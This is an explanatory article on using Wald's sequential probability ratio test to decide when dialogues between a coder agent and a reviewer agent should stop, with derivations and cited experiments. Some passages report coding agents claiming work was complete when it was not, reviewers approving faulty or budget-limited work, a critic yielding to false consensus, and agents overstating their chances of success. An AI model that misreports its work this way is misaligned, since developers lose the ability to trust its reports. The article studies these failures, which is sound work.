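# Wald's sequential probability ratio test as a stopping rule for dialogues between two coding agents

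## Two coding agents in dialogue and the decision to stop

Wald's sequential probability ratio test is a statistical procedure for choosing between two hypotheses as observations arrive. After each observation, the person using it either accepts one of the hypotheses or takes another observation. Abraham Wald devised it during the Second World War for jobs such as inspecting batches of goods, where every item tested costs money and the answer is often clear early.

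Developers face a similar decision when they pair two coding agents, as they often do. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write code and run commands. One agent, the coder, writes and revises a program, and the other, the reviewer, judges it by reading it or writing tests for it. They can keep exchanging messages for as long as someone pays for the computation, so the developer has to supply a stopping rule, which determines from the messages so far whether to stop or continue. Wald's test is the classical candidate, but whether it is suitable depends on what happens in the dialogue.

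### One dialogue from start to finish

Microsoft's *Reflection*, a tutorial for its agent framework AutoGen, includes the full log of a small example. The specification (the statement of what the program must do) is one sentence asking for a function to find the sum of all even numbers in a list. The coder, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, replies with a function whose one-line body adds up every number in the list that leaves no remainder when divided by two. This function is the first candidate program, meaning the current version in a given round. A round is one message from the coder followed by one from the reviewer.

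The reviewer fills in a form with comments on correctness, efficiency and safety, and a verdict that must be either APPROVE or REVISE. In the first round, the reviewer comments that the function sums the even numbers correctly but asks for a revision because non-integers in the list could cause errors. The coder adds a check that raises an error unless the input is a list containing only integers. The prompt for the second review includes the reviewer's earlier feedback and a request to check whether the coder has addressed it. The reviewer returns APPROVE, and the framework gives the second program to the user.

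Neither agent ran the code in this toy case, and the revision changed what the function does. Given a list containing 1.5 and 2, the first version returns 2 and the second stops with an error. The specification refers to numbers, so a user who takes it literally could call the first version correct and the approved one incorrect. The reviewer answered REVISE because of concerns about robustness, then APPROVE largely because the coder had done what it asked.

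A program is correct if it satisfies its specification. Researchers mostly measure correctness with hidden tests, which they run on the finished program and never show to the agents. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds. Tests that fail on the old code and pass on a reference solution check the new behaviour, and tests that pass on both check that the old behaviour survives. Agents may also get public checks to run as they work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) grades most of its tasks on separate hidden cases, so that an agent cannot tune its program to the cases that count. Hidden tests still only approximate the specification. *Multi-step SWE* cites an earlier review of the benchmark SWE-bench in which annotators flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. Experimental figures for "correct" programs carry some error of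 this sort.

### Reviewers, testers and coaches

The common forms of the dialogue differ mainly in how the second agent gets its evidence. Microsoft's reviewer only reads the code, while a tester runs the program. Anthropic describes a tester, used in application builds lasting several hours, that clicks through the running application in a browser as a user would. Before each stretch of work, the two agents agree on what will count as done. For the level editor in a game-making application, they agreed on 27 criteria. The tester then grades the result, and if any score is below its threshold, it sends the work back to the coder with a list of faults.

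A third form pairs a player, which writes the code, with a coach, which compiles and tests the program and compares it with a requirements document. *Adversarial Cooperation In Code Synthesis* (Block, 2025) describes one such system, g3, built at the payments company. Both agents have the requirements document, about a page long, from the start. g3 starts a fresh instance of each agent every turn, and the player works from the requirements and the coach's latest feedback. In one run, the player reported that its calculator service met every requirement. The coach found that the service did not enforce encrypted connections, accepted a rounding setting but never used it, and skipped the login check at two of its addresses.

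Block also tried withholding the coach's feedback. The player went on for four rounds and found something to improve each time, but the final program, a code repository viewer, could not load a repository. With the feedback, g3 met all the requirements for the same application in five passes. This is a single application, scored by the people who built the system, so it is weak evidence that coaching works in general. But it shows that a coder can make several rounds of plausible improvements and still not have a working program.

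### How the loops end

In practice, a loop ends when the agents reach a fixed cap on rounds, the reviewer approves, or the coder says it is done. Systems often combine these conditions.

Block typically sets the cap at 10 turns. A cap guarantees that the loop ends and limits its cost, but it depends only on the round number. The loop stops in round ten whether the coder finished the program in round one or still needs one more edit. A cap also doesn't settle what to do with the program when the turns run out. Block treats reaching the cap as a sign that the task was too complex for the loop. That may often be right, but the turns would also run out if the coach never approved anything.

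Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, measured how much a cap can waste, using a writer and a critic that answered questions instead of writing code. On 60 test questions, the answers after six rounds averaged 0.670 on a quality score between 0 and 1. The first drafts averaged 0.700 and used 86% fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers bill. The difference in quality could easily be noise, but the five extra rounds produced no measurable improvement. Short factual answers leave little to improve, so the result does not carry over directly to programs. Picking the best round of each dialogue in hindsight would have averaged 0.785, but a stopping rule can use only what has arrived by the time it stops.

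Stopping when the reviewer approves at least makes the decision depend on the content of the exchange. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that built a product of about a million lines with no handwritten code and had its coding agent, Codex, iterate "until all agent reviewers are satisfied". The weakness of this rule is that it accepts the reviewer's verdict, however often the reviewer approves incorrect programs. In early runs, Anthropic's tester found real faults, wrongly concluded they were minor, and approved the work. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, added a critic to check the reviewer, and found a case where the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. They call this false consensus.

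A reviewer sometimes approves work to stay within budget. In one example from the documentation of the agent framework AG2, which involves a text draft rather than code, the reviewer must approve by the fourth round to save money. A fourth-round approval in the log therefore doesn't show whether the draft met the rules or the reviewer had reached the limit.

Letting the coder decide when to stop is the simplest arrangement, and a common one. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), Claude stops ordinary prompted work when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported a similar feature in Codex, which loops until the agent judges the goal complete or the token budget runs out.

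Here only the coder checks its own reading of the task. Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents often stop early and report success after checking their work only against their own expectations. *FeatureArc* has agents extend their own code in stages, and in 94.9% of the stages that came after a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database task in which new, rebuilt and recovered tables all needed the same indexes. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But for tables whose key already had a certain form, the code exited before creating the indexes, and the passing tests had not established that this case worked.

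A developer can have another model decide when to stop, as one command in Anthropic's Claude Code does. According to Anthropic's documentation, a small model reads the developer's condition and the conversation after each turn, and returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". It runs no commands and opens no files. Using a separate model means the coding agent doesn't judge its own work, but if the agent shows passing tests that don't check what the developer wanted, the small model can't independently detect the problem.

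### Three reasons to stop

A log entry such as "stopped after round six" can hide quite different situations.

One reason to stop the dialogue is that the agents have settled whether the program is correct. A single valid input on which the program gives a wrong answer shows that it is incorrect, and further review cannot change that. Correctness is harder to establish. A proof would establish it, but a run of favourable verdicts can settle the question only in a weaker sense, by bringing the risk of a wrong acceptance below what the developer tolerates. Wald's test stops when the question is settled in this weaker sense, at boundaries determined by the tolerated error rates.

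Further messages may also be redundant while the question is still open. Suppose a reviewer reads an unchanged program for the fifth time, under the same instructions, and repeats its fourth comment. The program may well be wrong, but a sixth reading is unlikely to reveal it. Claude Code has a rule for something close to this: if the coder keeps answering the evaluator for several turns without using any tool, the software ends the loop, prints a warning and leaves the goal marked as unmet. Leaving it unmet seems right, because a reviewer having nothing new to add is no reason to accept the program. The developer then needs a different kind of evidence, perhaps from running the program.

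Another message could also help but cost more than it is worth. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) values a correct program at 100 units and, in one setting, charges 90 for a full run of the decisive tests. Testing and submitting a program with an 80% chance of being correct would then bring in 80 units on average but cost 90. It is better to stop without running the tests, even though this leaves the uncertainty about the program unresolved.

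### What a probability of correctness means

An 80% chance that a program is correct describes an observer's uncertainty, since the program and a precise specification already determine whether it is correct. Similarly, someone who has not computed the thousandth digit of pi can sensibly give each of the ten digits a one in ten chance, although only one of them is right. Working out whether a program is correct is often impractical. A function of two 64-bit integers, for example, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

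The share of correct programs in a population of similar programs can serve as the prior probability that a new program is correct, before anyone has looked at it. Papamarkou and colleagues had six models write programs for nine benchmarks and counted how many passed the decisive tests. The share ranged from 0.05, for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the programming contest problems of CodeContests, to 0.96, for Qwen3-Coder on the repair tasks of HumanEvalFix. It depends heavily on the choice of population. Programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 passed at a rate of 0.07 on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench and 0.91 on HumanEval+. A developer whose tasks resemble neither benchmark still has to choose a population, and may choose one whose pass rate is a poor estimate for their own programs.

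Agents' own estimates of their chance of success are unreliable. In the opening example of *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one agent estimates a 72% chance of success before any code exists, and another raises the estimate to 78% midway through the work. The three models in the experiment succeeded between 22% and 35% of the time, and all of them overestimated their chances.

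The posterior probability is what the prior becomes once the evidence is in. Take a reviewer who passes 80% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones, and give it 1,000 programs with a prior of 0.07. It passes 56 of the 70 correct programs and 372 of the 930 incorrect ones. Of the 428 programs that pass, 56 are correct, so the posterior after a pass is 56/428, or about 13%. The same arithmetic with other priors gives:

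| Prior | Posterior after one pass | Posterior after one fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

A program that fails review in the bottom row is still far more likely to be correct than one that passes in the top row, yet a rule that stops at the first approval treats a pass the same way in every row. Whatever the prior, a pass doubles the odds, meaning the number of correct programs for each incorrect one, because correct programs pass 80% of the time and incorrect ones 40%. This factor of two is the likelihood ratio that Wald's test uses.

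## How Wald's sequential probability ratio test works

### The wartime problem

During the Second World War, the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, directed by W. Allen Wallis, studied how to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, say 1,000, and declared a design better if it won more than 53% of them. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes a Navy captain, Garret L. Schuyler, who objected that such a test could be wasteful because a seasoned ordnance officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was obviously better.

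Wallis and his colleague, the economist Milton Friedman, suspected that a test designed for early stopping could beat the best fixed-size test. Friedman was fairly confident they could work out the theory themselves, but Wallis had doubts, and they eventually took the idea to Abraham Wald. Wald was unenthusiastic at first. He phoned the next day to say the idea made sense but he expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say they were more powerful and he knew how to make them. Wallis's recollections appear in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020).

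The government restricted the work at first. Wald made the theory public in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), and his book *Sequential Analysis* followed in 1947.

### From verdicts to a running total

In a coding dialogue, the two hypotheses are H1, that the candidate program is correct, and H0, that it is incorrect. The test requires the probability of each possible verdict under each hypothesis. The reviewer from the earlier example passes 80% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones. Suppose the coder doesn't change the program and the developer asks for one verdict after another, each from a fresh copy of the reviewer.

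The likelihood ratio is the probability of the verdicts so far if the program is correct, divided by their probability if it is incorrect. For one pass it is 0.8/0.4 = 2, and for one fail it is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The developer can multiply these factors if the verdicts are conditionally independent, meaning that earlier verdicts don't help predict later ones once it is known whether the program is correct. The ratio after p passes and f fails is then 2^p/3^f.

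Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios. With natural logarithms, each pass adds 0.693 to a running total that starts at zero, and each fail subtracts 1.099. A fail counts about 1.6 times as much as a pass because incorrect programs fail three times as often as correct ones, while correct programs pass only twice as often as incorrect ones.

The developer then chooses two tolerated error rates. Alpha is the probability of accepting an incorrect program, and beta is the probability of rejecting a correct one. (Statisticians usually describe alpha as the probability of rejecting H0 when it is true, which here comes to the same thing.) From these, Wald's formulas give an upper and a lower boundary for the likelihood ratio:

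A = (1 − beta)/alpha and B = beta/(1 − alpha).

After every verdict, the developer accepts the program if the ratio is at least A, rejects it if the ratio is at most B, and otherwise asks for another verdict. With alpha and beta both at 0.05, A is 19 and B is 1/19, or plus and minus 2.944 on the logarithmic scale.

One possible review goes like this:

| Verdict | Result | Likelihood ratio | Running total |
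|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 2 | 0.693 |
| 2 | pass | 4 | 1.386 |
| 3 | fail | 1.33 | 0.288 |
| 4 | pass | 2.67 | 0.981 |
| 5 | pass | 5.33 | 1.674 |
| 6 | pass | 10.67 | 2.367 |
| 7 | pass | 21.33 | 3.060 |

The seventh verdict takes the total past 2.944, and the developer accepts. Without the fail, five passes would have been enough, since they bring the ratio to 32. Three straight fails would bring the ratio to 1/27, and the developer would reject.

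### Where the boundaries come from

The formulas for A and B follow from how likely correct and incorrect programs are to produce a given sequence of verdicts. When the test accepts, the likelihood ratio is at least A, so a correct program is at least A times as likely as an incorrect one to produce that sequence. For example, a correct program passes five times in a row with probability 0.328, and an incorrect one does so with probability 0.010.

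The same holds for the sum over all accepting sequences, so the probability of accepting a correct program is at least A times the probability of accepting an incorrect one. Write alpha′ and beta′ for the error rates that the test actually has, as opposed to the tolerated ones. Then 1 − beta′ ≥ A × alpha′, or

alpha′ ≤ (1 − beta′)/A.

The matching argument for the rejecting sequences gives beta′ ≤ B × (1 − alpha′).

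If the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, both statements would be equations. Substituting the tolerated rates for alpha′ and beta′ and solving for A and B would then give Wald's formulas. But the ratio usually jumps past the boundary, as it did above when it went from 10.67 to 21.33. The formulas are therefore approximations, and the actual error rates can differ from the tolerated ones.

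The inequalities still limit how far the error rates can exceed their targets. Since 1 − beta′ cannot be more than 1, alpha′ is at most 1/A, which equals alpha/(1 − beta). Likewise, beta′ is at most beta/(1 − alpha). In the standard example both limits are 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) lists these limits and a third, which is that the two actual error rates add up to at most alpha + beta. So if one of them exceeds its target, the other must be below its own by at least as much.

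The limits become looser when one of the tolerated rates is large. If a developer tolerates a 20% risk of rejecting a correct program and a 5% risk of accepting an incorrect one, the upper boundary is 16, which guarantees only that alpha′ is at most 6.25%. For a strict guarantee, Fischer and Ramdas give the more conservative boundaries 1/alpha and beta. In the standard example these are 20 and 1/20, and using them changes no decision in the first 18 verdicts.

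The argument holds only if the ratio uses the true probability of each whole sequence under both hypotheses. If the verdicts depend on one another, multiplying by 2 and 1/3 gives the wrong ratio, and the limits no longer apply. According to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, the actual error rates can then be orders of magnitude above the target.

### How long the test takes

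Wald's test has no maximum length, but with independent verdicts it stops with probability 1. In the standard example the boundaries are 5.889 apart on the logarithmic scale, and nine passes add 6.238, so nine straight passes will end the test wherever the total stands. A correct program has a 13% chance of getting them in any block of nine verdicts. The chance of no decision after k such blocks is therefore at most 0.87^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. For an incorrect program the same argument works with six straight fails. Lecture notes from MIT, *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), prove the general result, which also implies that the average length is finite.

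The average length follows from Wald's identity:

average total at the stopping point = average number of verdicts × average step.

The drift is the average change in the log-likelihood ratio per verdict. It is 0.8 × 0.693 − 0.2 × 1.099 = 0.335 for a correct program and 0.4 × 0.693 − 0.6 × 1.099 = −0.382 for an incorrect one.

If we ignore jumps past the boundary, the total for a correct program ends at 2.944 with probability 0.95 and at −2.944 with probability 0.05, for an average of 2.650. Dividing this by 0.335, the average change per verdict, shows that the test needs about 7.9 verdicts on average. For an incorrect program, the average total is −2.650 and the average change per verdict is −0.382, so the test needs about 6.9.

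The identity holds because the decision to ask for a seventh verdict, for example, depends only on the first six. The seventh is independent of those, so its average step is the same in the dialogues that get that far as it would be in all dialogues. Each verdict the developer asks for therefore contributes the drift on average. The identity would not hold for a rule that stopped just before the first fail, because the decision to stop would depend on the next verdict, and every step counted would be a pass. For the same reason, it does not hold for a log from which someone has removed the failing reviews.

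The boundaries depend only on the tolerated error rates, so the reviewer's accuracy affects only how far each verdict moves the likelihood ratio. With a reviewer who passes 60% of correct programs and 50% of incorrect ones, the boundaries would still be 19 and 1/19. But the log-likelihood ratio would drift only about 0.02 per verdict, up for a correct program and down for an incorrect one, so a decision would take about 130 verdicts on average.

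### Overshoot

Statisticians call the distance by which the ratio jumps past a boundary the overshoot. In the standard example it is often large. Four straight passes bring the ratio to 16, just short of 19, and the fifth doubles it to 32. The test ends up with more evidence than the developer asked for, so it makes fewer errors and takes longer. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible sequences of verdicts gives the exact figures:

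| | Ignoring overshoot | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect programs accepted | 5% | about 3.5% |
| Correct programs rejected | 5% | about 3.5% |
| Average verdicts, correct program | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Average verdicts, incorrect program | 6.9 | 8.2 |

Actual error rates fall further below their targets when each observation is more informative. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 tests between two very different distributions, with target error rates of 5% and 10%. The tests stopped after 1.59 observations on average, and the actual error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%.

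In some cases there is no overshoot. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) studies a coin whose bias is equally large in one direction or the other. The corresponding reviewer would pass 80% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, so each verdict would multiply the ratio by 4 or 1/4. The test then stops when passes outnumber fails, or fails outnumber passes, by a fixed number. With a lead of two, the ratio ends at exactly 16 or 1/16, and both error rates are exactly 1/17, or 5.9%. With a lead of three, they drop to 1/65, or 1.5%. No symmetric test with this reviewer has error rates of exactly 5%, so a developer who insists on at most 5% has to use a lead of three, which takes more verdicts on average.

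Overshoot lengthens the test, but most of the extra verdicts make it more accurate. Wald also proved a lower bound on the average length of any test with given error rates. For correct programs and error rates of 5%, the bound is the 7.9 verdicts calculated above. At the actual error rates of about 3.5%, it rises to about 9.2, and the test's average is less than a tenth of a verdict higher. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that the remaining gap measures how much the overshoot varies from one run to another.

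### A cap on rounds

A test without a maximum length is hard to budget for, so developers will usually want to add a cap, which statisticians call truncation. According to TU Berlin, the usual method is to force a decision at the cap based on which side of a midpoint, typically zero, the running total is on.

The effect of the cap depends heavily on where it is set. Block typically allows ten turns, which gives ten verdicts at one per turn. In the standard example, the test is still undecided after ten verdicts for 25% of correct programs and 26% of incorrect ones. These undecided programs have seven, six or five passes. Seven passes give a ratio of 4.7, so a forced decision accepts the program. Six passes give 0.79 and five give 0.13, so a forced decision rejects it. With forced decisions, the test accepts 6.1% of incorrect programs and rejects 11.8% of correct ones, and the latter rate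 is more than twice the tolerated 5%.

With a cap of 20, about 4% of programs are still undecided at the end, and the error rates are 4.1% and 4.6%. This fits TU Berlin's rule of thumb that truncation usually has a negligible effect if the cap is at least twice the expected length under H1.

The developer could also accept only those programs whose ratio reaches the upper boundary. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), which concerns online experiments, handles tests that run out of time the same way. A cap can then only lower the rate of wrong acceptances. With a cap of ten verdicts, the rate in the standard example is 2.7%. However, 28% of correct programs aren't accepted, and most of these are undecided rather than rejected. It makes sense to record them as undecided, so the developer can look for other evidence instead of sending the coder to repair a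 correct program.

### The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem

*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proves that no other test of the same two hypotheses needs fewer verdicts on average than Wald's test, provided it accepts incorrect programs no more often and rejects correct ones no more often. This holds both for correct programs and for incorrect ones, so no such test can get through correct programs faster by spending longer on incorrect ones.

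In the standard example, a test with a fixed number of verdicts needs at least 17 to keep both error rates below 5%, and it accepts the program if 11 or more are passes. Its error rates are 3.5% and 3.8%, almost the same as those of Wald's test, which needs only about half as many verdicts on average. The theorem is about averages, though, and Wald's test takes more than 17 verdicts for about one correct program in ten.

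The theorem requires both hypotheses to be simple, meaning that each specifies a single probability distribution for the observations. In the standard example, every correct program must have an 80% chance of passing and every incorrect one a 40% chance. The observations must also be independent and have the same distribution. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, states these conditions and fills some gaps in the original proof. For example, one step required that the test end with probability 1, but the obvious way to prove this used the result of that same step.

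The optimality theorem compares the test only with tests whose error rates are no higher than its own actual rates. As Fischer and Ramdas point out, a test that uses Wald's approximate boundaries need not be the shortest one at the tolerated rates. In the standard example, the actual error rates are about 3.5%, and no test with rates at or below those can be shorter on average. The theorem does not rule out a shorter test with error rates at the tolerated 5%.

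The proof shows why independence matters. Wald and Wolfowitz assigned a loss to each observation and to each kind of error, and asked when taking another observation lowers the expected total loss. If the verdicts are independent and their probabilities are known, two dialogues with the same likelihood ratio have the same expected future loss, whatever their earlier verdicts were. The decision to continue can therefore depend only on the ratio. The ratios at which continuing lowers the expected loss form a single interval, and its two ends are the boundaries.

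If later verdicts depend on earlier ones, two dialogues with the same ratio can have different probabilities for the verdicts still to come, and fixed boundaries may no longer be the best choice. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that a test with two thresholds is in general suboptimal without conditional independence. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of T. L. Lai's work, explains that the Wald–Wolfowitz argument does not hold for dependent data, but that Lai showed Wald's test to be nearly optimal for many such models when the tolerated error rates are very small. That result assumes that the statistician knows how the observations depend on each other and calculates the ratio accordingly.

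### The chance that an accepted program is wrong

An alpha of 5% means that the test accepts 5% of incorrect programs. The share of accepted programs that are incorrect also depends on the prior, so it may not be 5%.

Take 1,000 programs and the two priors from the earlier example, 0.07 for hard contest problems and 0.91 for an easy benchmark, and suppose that both error rates are exactly 5%:

| Prior | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are incorrect |
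|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 66.5 of 70 | 46.5 of 930 | 41% |
| 0.91 | 864.5 of 910 | 4.5 of 90 | 0.5% |

The test has the same error rates in both rows, yet an accepted program is about 80 times as likely to be incorrect in the first row as in the second. With the actual error rates of about 3.5%, about a third of the accepted programs in the first row would still be incorrect.

A developer who wants accepted programs to be correct 95% of the time must account for the prior. With a prior of 0.07, the odds start at 7 to 93. Five straight passes multiply them by 32, which gives a 71% chance that the program is correct. Reaching 95% requires a likelihood ratio of about 252, or eight straight passes. With a prior of 0.91, a single pass is enough.

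Wald's test doesn't use a prior, so its error rates stay the same whatever the mix of correct and incorrect programs, as long as the reviewer's pass rates for each kind don't change. A developer who doesn't know the prior can therefore still use these error rates, but can't determine from them alone how far to trust a particular acceptance.

### What each result assumes

The results above rest on different assumptions, and a dialogue can violate some of them without affecting the others.

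| Result | What it assumes | In the standard example |
|---|---|---|
| Error bounds: alpha′ ≤ alpha/(1 − beta), beta′ ≤ beta/(1 − alpha) | The likelihood ratio uses the true probability of the whole sequence of verdicts under each hypothesis. Multiplying by 2 and 1/3 achieves this only if verdicts are conditionally independent and the pass rates are 80% and 40%. A cap is harmless if undecided programs count as neither accepted nor rejected. | Both at most 5.3%, in fact about 3.5% |
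| Certain termination | Verdicts are conditionally independent, with the same pass rate throughout. The two hypotheses give different pass rates. | Probability 1, with no maximum length |
| Expected length from Wald's identity | The conditions for termination hold, the drift is known, and the decision to stop uses only past verdicts. The simple formula also ignores overshoot. | 7.9 and 6.9 verdicts by the formula, 9.2 and 8.2 exactly |
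| Wald–Wolfowitz optimality | Verdicts are conditionally independent with constant pass rates, and both hypotheses are simple. There is no cap. The competing test has error rates no higher than the actual ones of Wald's test. | Shortest on average among tests with error rates no higher than its own of about 3.5% |

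## Agreement, stability and correctness are different hypotheses

In the standard example, the pass rates of 80% and 40% come from sorting programs into correct and incorrect ones and counting how often the reviewer passes each kind. Sorting them this way makes Wald's test a test of correctness. Suppose a developer instead sorted old dialogues by whether the two agents ended up agreeing, and measured the reviewer's pass rates in those two groups. The same formulas would still apply. With alpha at 0.05, the test would wrongly declare agreement in about 5% of the dialogues that have none, but it would not limit how often an accepted program is incorrect.

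Stopping rules for language models have targeted at least four different hypotheses:

- The agents agree.
- The draft has stopped changing.
- This is the answer the model gives most often.
- The answer is correct.

On easy tasks, all four are usually true at once, so a rule that tests one of the first three can seem to test correctness until it is used on harder tasks.

### A wrong program that meets the other three

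*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a task from the contest site Codeforces. The program receives a string containing question marks, and a target string. It must replace each question mark with a letter so that the target's letters appear in the string in order, or report that this is impossible. For "ab??e" and the target "abcde", it should return "abcde".

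Dai and colleagues sampled programs from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and grouped those that behaved identically. Only 7% of the programs were correct, while 23%, the largest group, shared a bug. These programs didn't move on to the next letter of the target, so they reported that "ab??e" was impossible. Dai and colleagues also had the model write a postcondition, a check that every valid output must pass. In 73% of attempts, the postcondition didn't fully check answers of "impossible" and accepted both the buggy program and the correct one.

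In a hypothetical dialogue, the coder submits the buggy program and the reviewer, running on the same model, checks it against that postcondition. The program passes the check, so the reviewer approves it. When asked for another round, the coder has no reported fault to fix and submits the same file again. The agents agree, the draft has stopped changing, and the program is the one the model writes most often, but it still fails on "ab??e".

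Although the dialogue is invented, the frequencies are real. If the coder drew its program and the reviewer drew its postcondition independently, this pairing would occur in about 17% of dialogues, while the coder would start with a correct program in only 7% of them.

### Stopping when the agents agree

The simplest agreement rules only count answers. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, end a debate when the entropy of the agents' answers falls below a threshold. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are and is zero when every agent gives the same one. The threshold rises with the number of agents, so what counts as agreement depends on how many agents there are. On a question with four options, three agents have to be unanimous, but by the same formula seven agents can stop on a 4–3 split.

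With seven agents running on small models, the rule's answers to ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark were correct 45% to 54% of the time, depending on the model. This was often better than the alternatives, but a developer who assumed an answer was correct because the debate had ended would have been wrong about half the time.

Agreement is still evidence of correctness. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), independently trained models solved the same problems without seeing each other's work. On HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions, the models were unanimous on 147 of 164 problems. The agreed program passed the tests on 140 of those 147 (95.2%), compared with 9 of the 17 (52.9%) where the models were split.

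From these counts a developer can work out what agreement is worth as an observation in Wald's test:

| | Correct (149) | Incorrect (15) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models unanimous | 140 (94%) | 7 (47%) | 2.0 |
| Models split | 9 (6%) | 8 (53%) | 0.11 |

Unanimity doubles the odds that the program is correct, as one pass from the reviewer does in the standard example. That ratio of 2 is far below the 19 at which the test would accept. A split is much more informative, since it cuts the odds by a factor of about nine. Both ratios are rough because there were only 15 incorrect programs.

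One reason to give a split more weight than agreement is that, as *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) points out, if two programs behave differently on the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. Two programs that behave identically may both be right or share a bug. The exception is a task with several valid outputs, where programs that differ can both be right. In the question-mark task, for example, the input "??" with the target "a" allows both "aa" and "ab".

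Liu calls the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no rule based on agreement can detect these errors. In the simplest version of Liu's model, the floor for M models is

s^M × (probability that all M models are wrong),

where s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. Take four models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with s = 0.5. If they err independently, the floor is 0.5⁴ × 0.2⁴, or 0.01%. If they all fail on the same 20% of questions, it is 0.5⁴ × 0.2, or 1.25%, which is 125 times as high.

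Liu measured a floor of zero on two years of the mathematics competition AIME, 3.0% on the graduate science questions of GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where each question has only nine wrong options. For code, the seven unanimous failures on HumanEval+ put the floor at about 4%. That is higher than one might expect, since the benchmark's problems are easy and a program can be wrong in countless ways.

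### Wald's test on a consensus score

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses Wald's test to decide when a debate should stop. Three agents, running on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer a question and revise their answers over several rounds. After each round, a judge, also running on Claude Opus 4.6, reads their latest positions and gives a consensus score from 0 to 1 for how closely they align. This score replaces the reviewer's pass or fail.

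A score can take any value in its range, so the test needs two probability distributions instead of two pass rates. Morandi chose Beta distributions, whose density at a score s is proportional to

s^(a−1) × (1 − s)^(b−1).

The parameters a and b determine where the scores cluster. Each round adds log(f1(s)/f0(s)) to the running total, where f1 and f0 are the densities under H1 and H0. Alpha and beta are both 0.05, so the boundaries are again plus and minus 2.944. If the total is still between them after eight rounds, the debate ends and the system labels the majority answer as capped.

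In one of Morandi's worked examples, f1 is Beta(6, 3), with a mean of 0.67, and f0 is Beta(3.5, 6), with a mean of 0.37. A score of 0.85 in the first round adds 4.71 to the total, enough to stop at once.

Morandi first defines H1 as the hypothesis that the agents have converged, and H0 as the hypothesis that they haven't. Under these definitions, a developer would fit f1 to debates that ended in consensus and f0 to debates that didn't. In the experiment with real models, however, Morandi used 40 calibration questions from each benchmark and fitted f1 to the scores of debates that ended in a correct answer and f0 to the scores of those that ended in a wrong one. The same algorithm was then testing correctness, with consensus as the observation.

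The experiment used 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and 200 from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Neither benchmark involves code. Morandi compared the sequential test with a fixed debate of five rounds and with a single vote, in which each agent answers once and the majority wins:

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
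|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Single vote | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| GSM8K | Wald's test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | Single vote | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU | Wald's test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The drop from 99.0% to 97.0% on GSM8K is about 1.4 standard errors.

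On GSM8K the fitted distributions were far apart, with a mean score of 0.85 for debates that ended correctly and 0.38 for the others. Nearly every debate stopped after one round, which cut the number of calls by a factor of 3.7 compared with five rounds. But five rounds had not improved on a single vote, which used less compute than the test because it needed no judge.

On MMLU, the test reached the eight-round cap for 99.5% of questions. The judge's mean consensus score was about the same for correct answers (0.93) as for wrong ones (0.95). Morandi estimated the average evidence per round at roughly zero for correct answers and 0.10 for wrong ones. By Wald's identity, as in the standard example, the test would need an average of about 27 rounds (2.65/0.10) to decide even about a wrong answer.

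Morandi thinks the test behaved properly, since a score that carries no information gives no grounds for stopping early. That is true of the test, but if the scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, collecting eight of them is a waste, and a developer would do better to take the first vote and look for another kind of evidence. Morandi does recommend using the calibration as a warning before deployment, which would have avoided the 32 calls.

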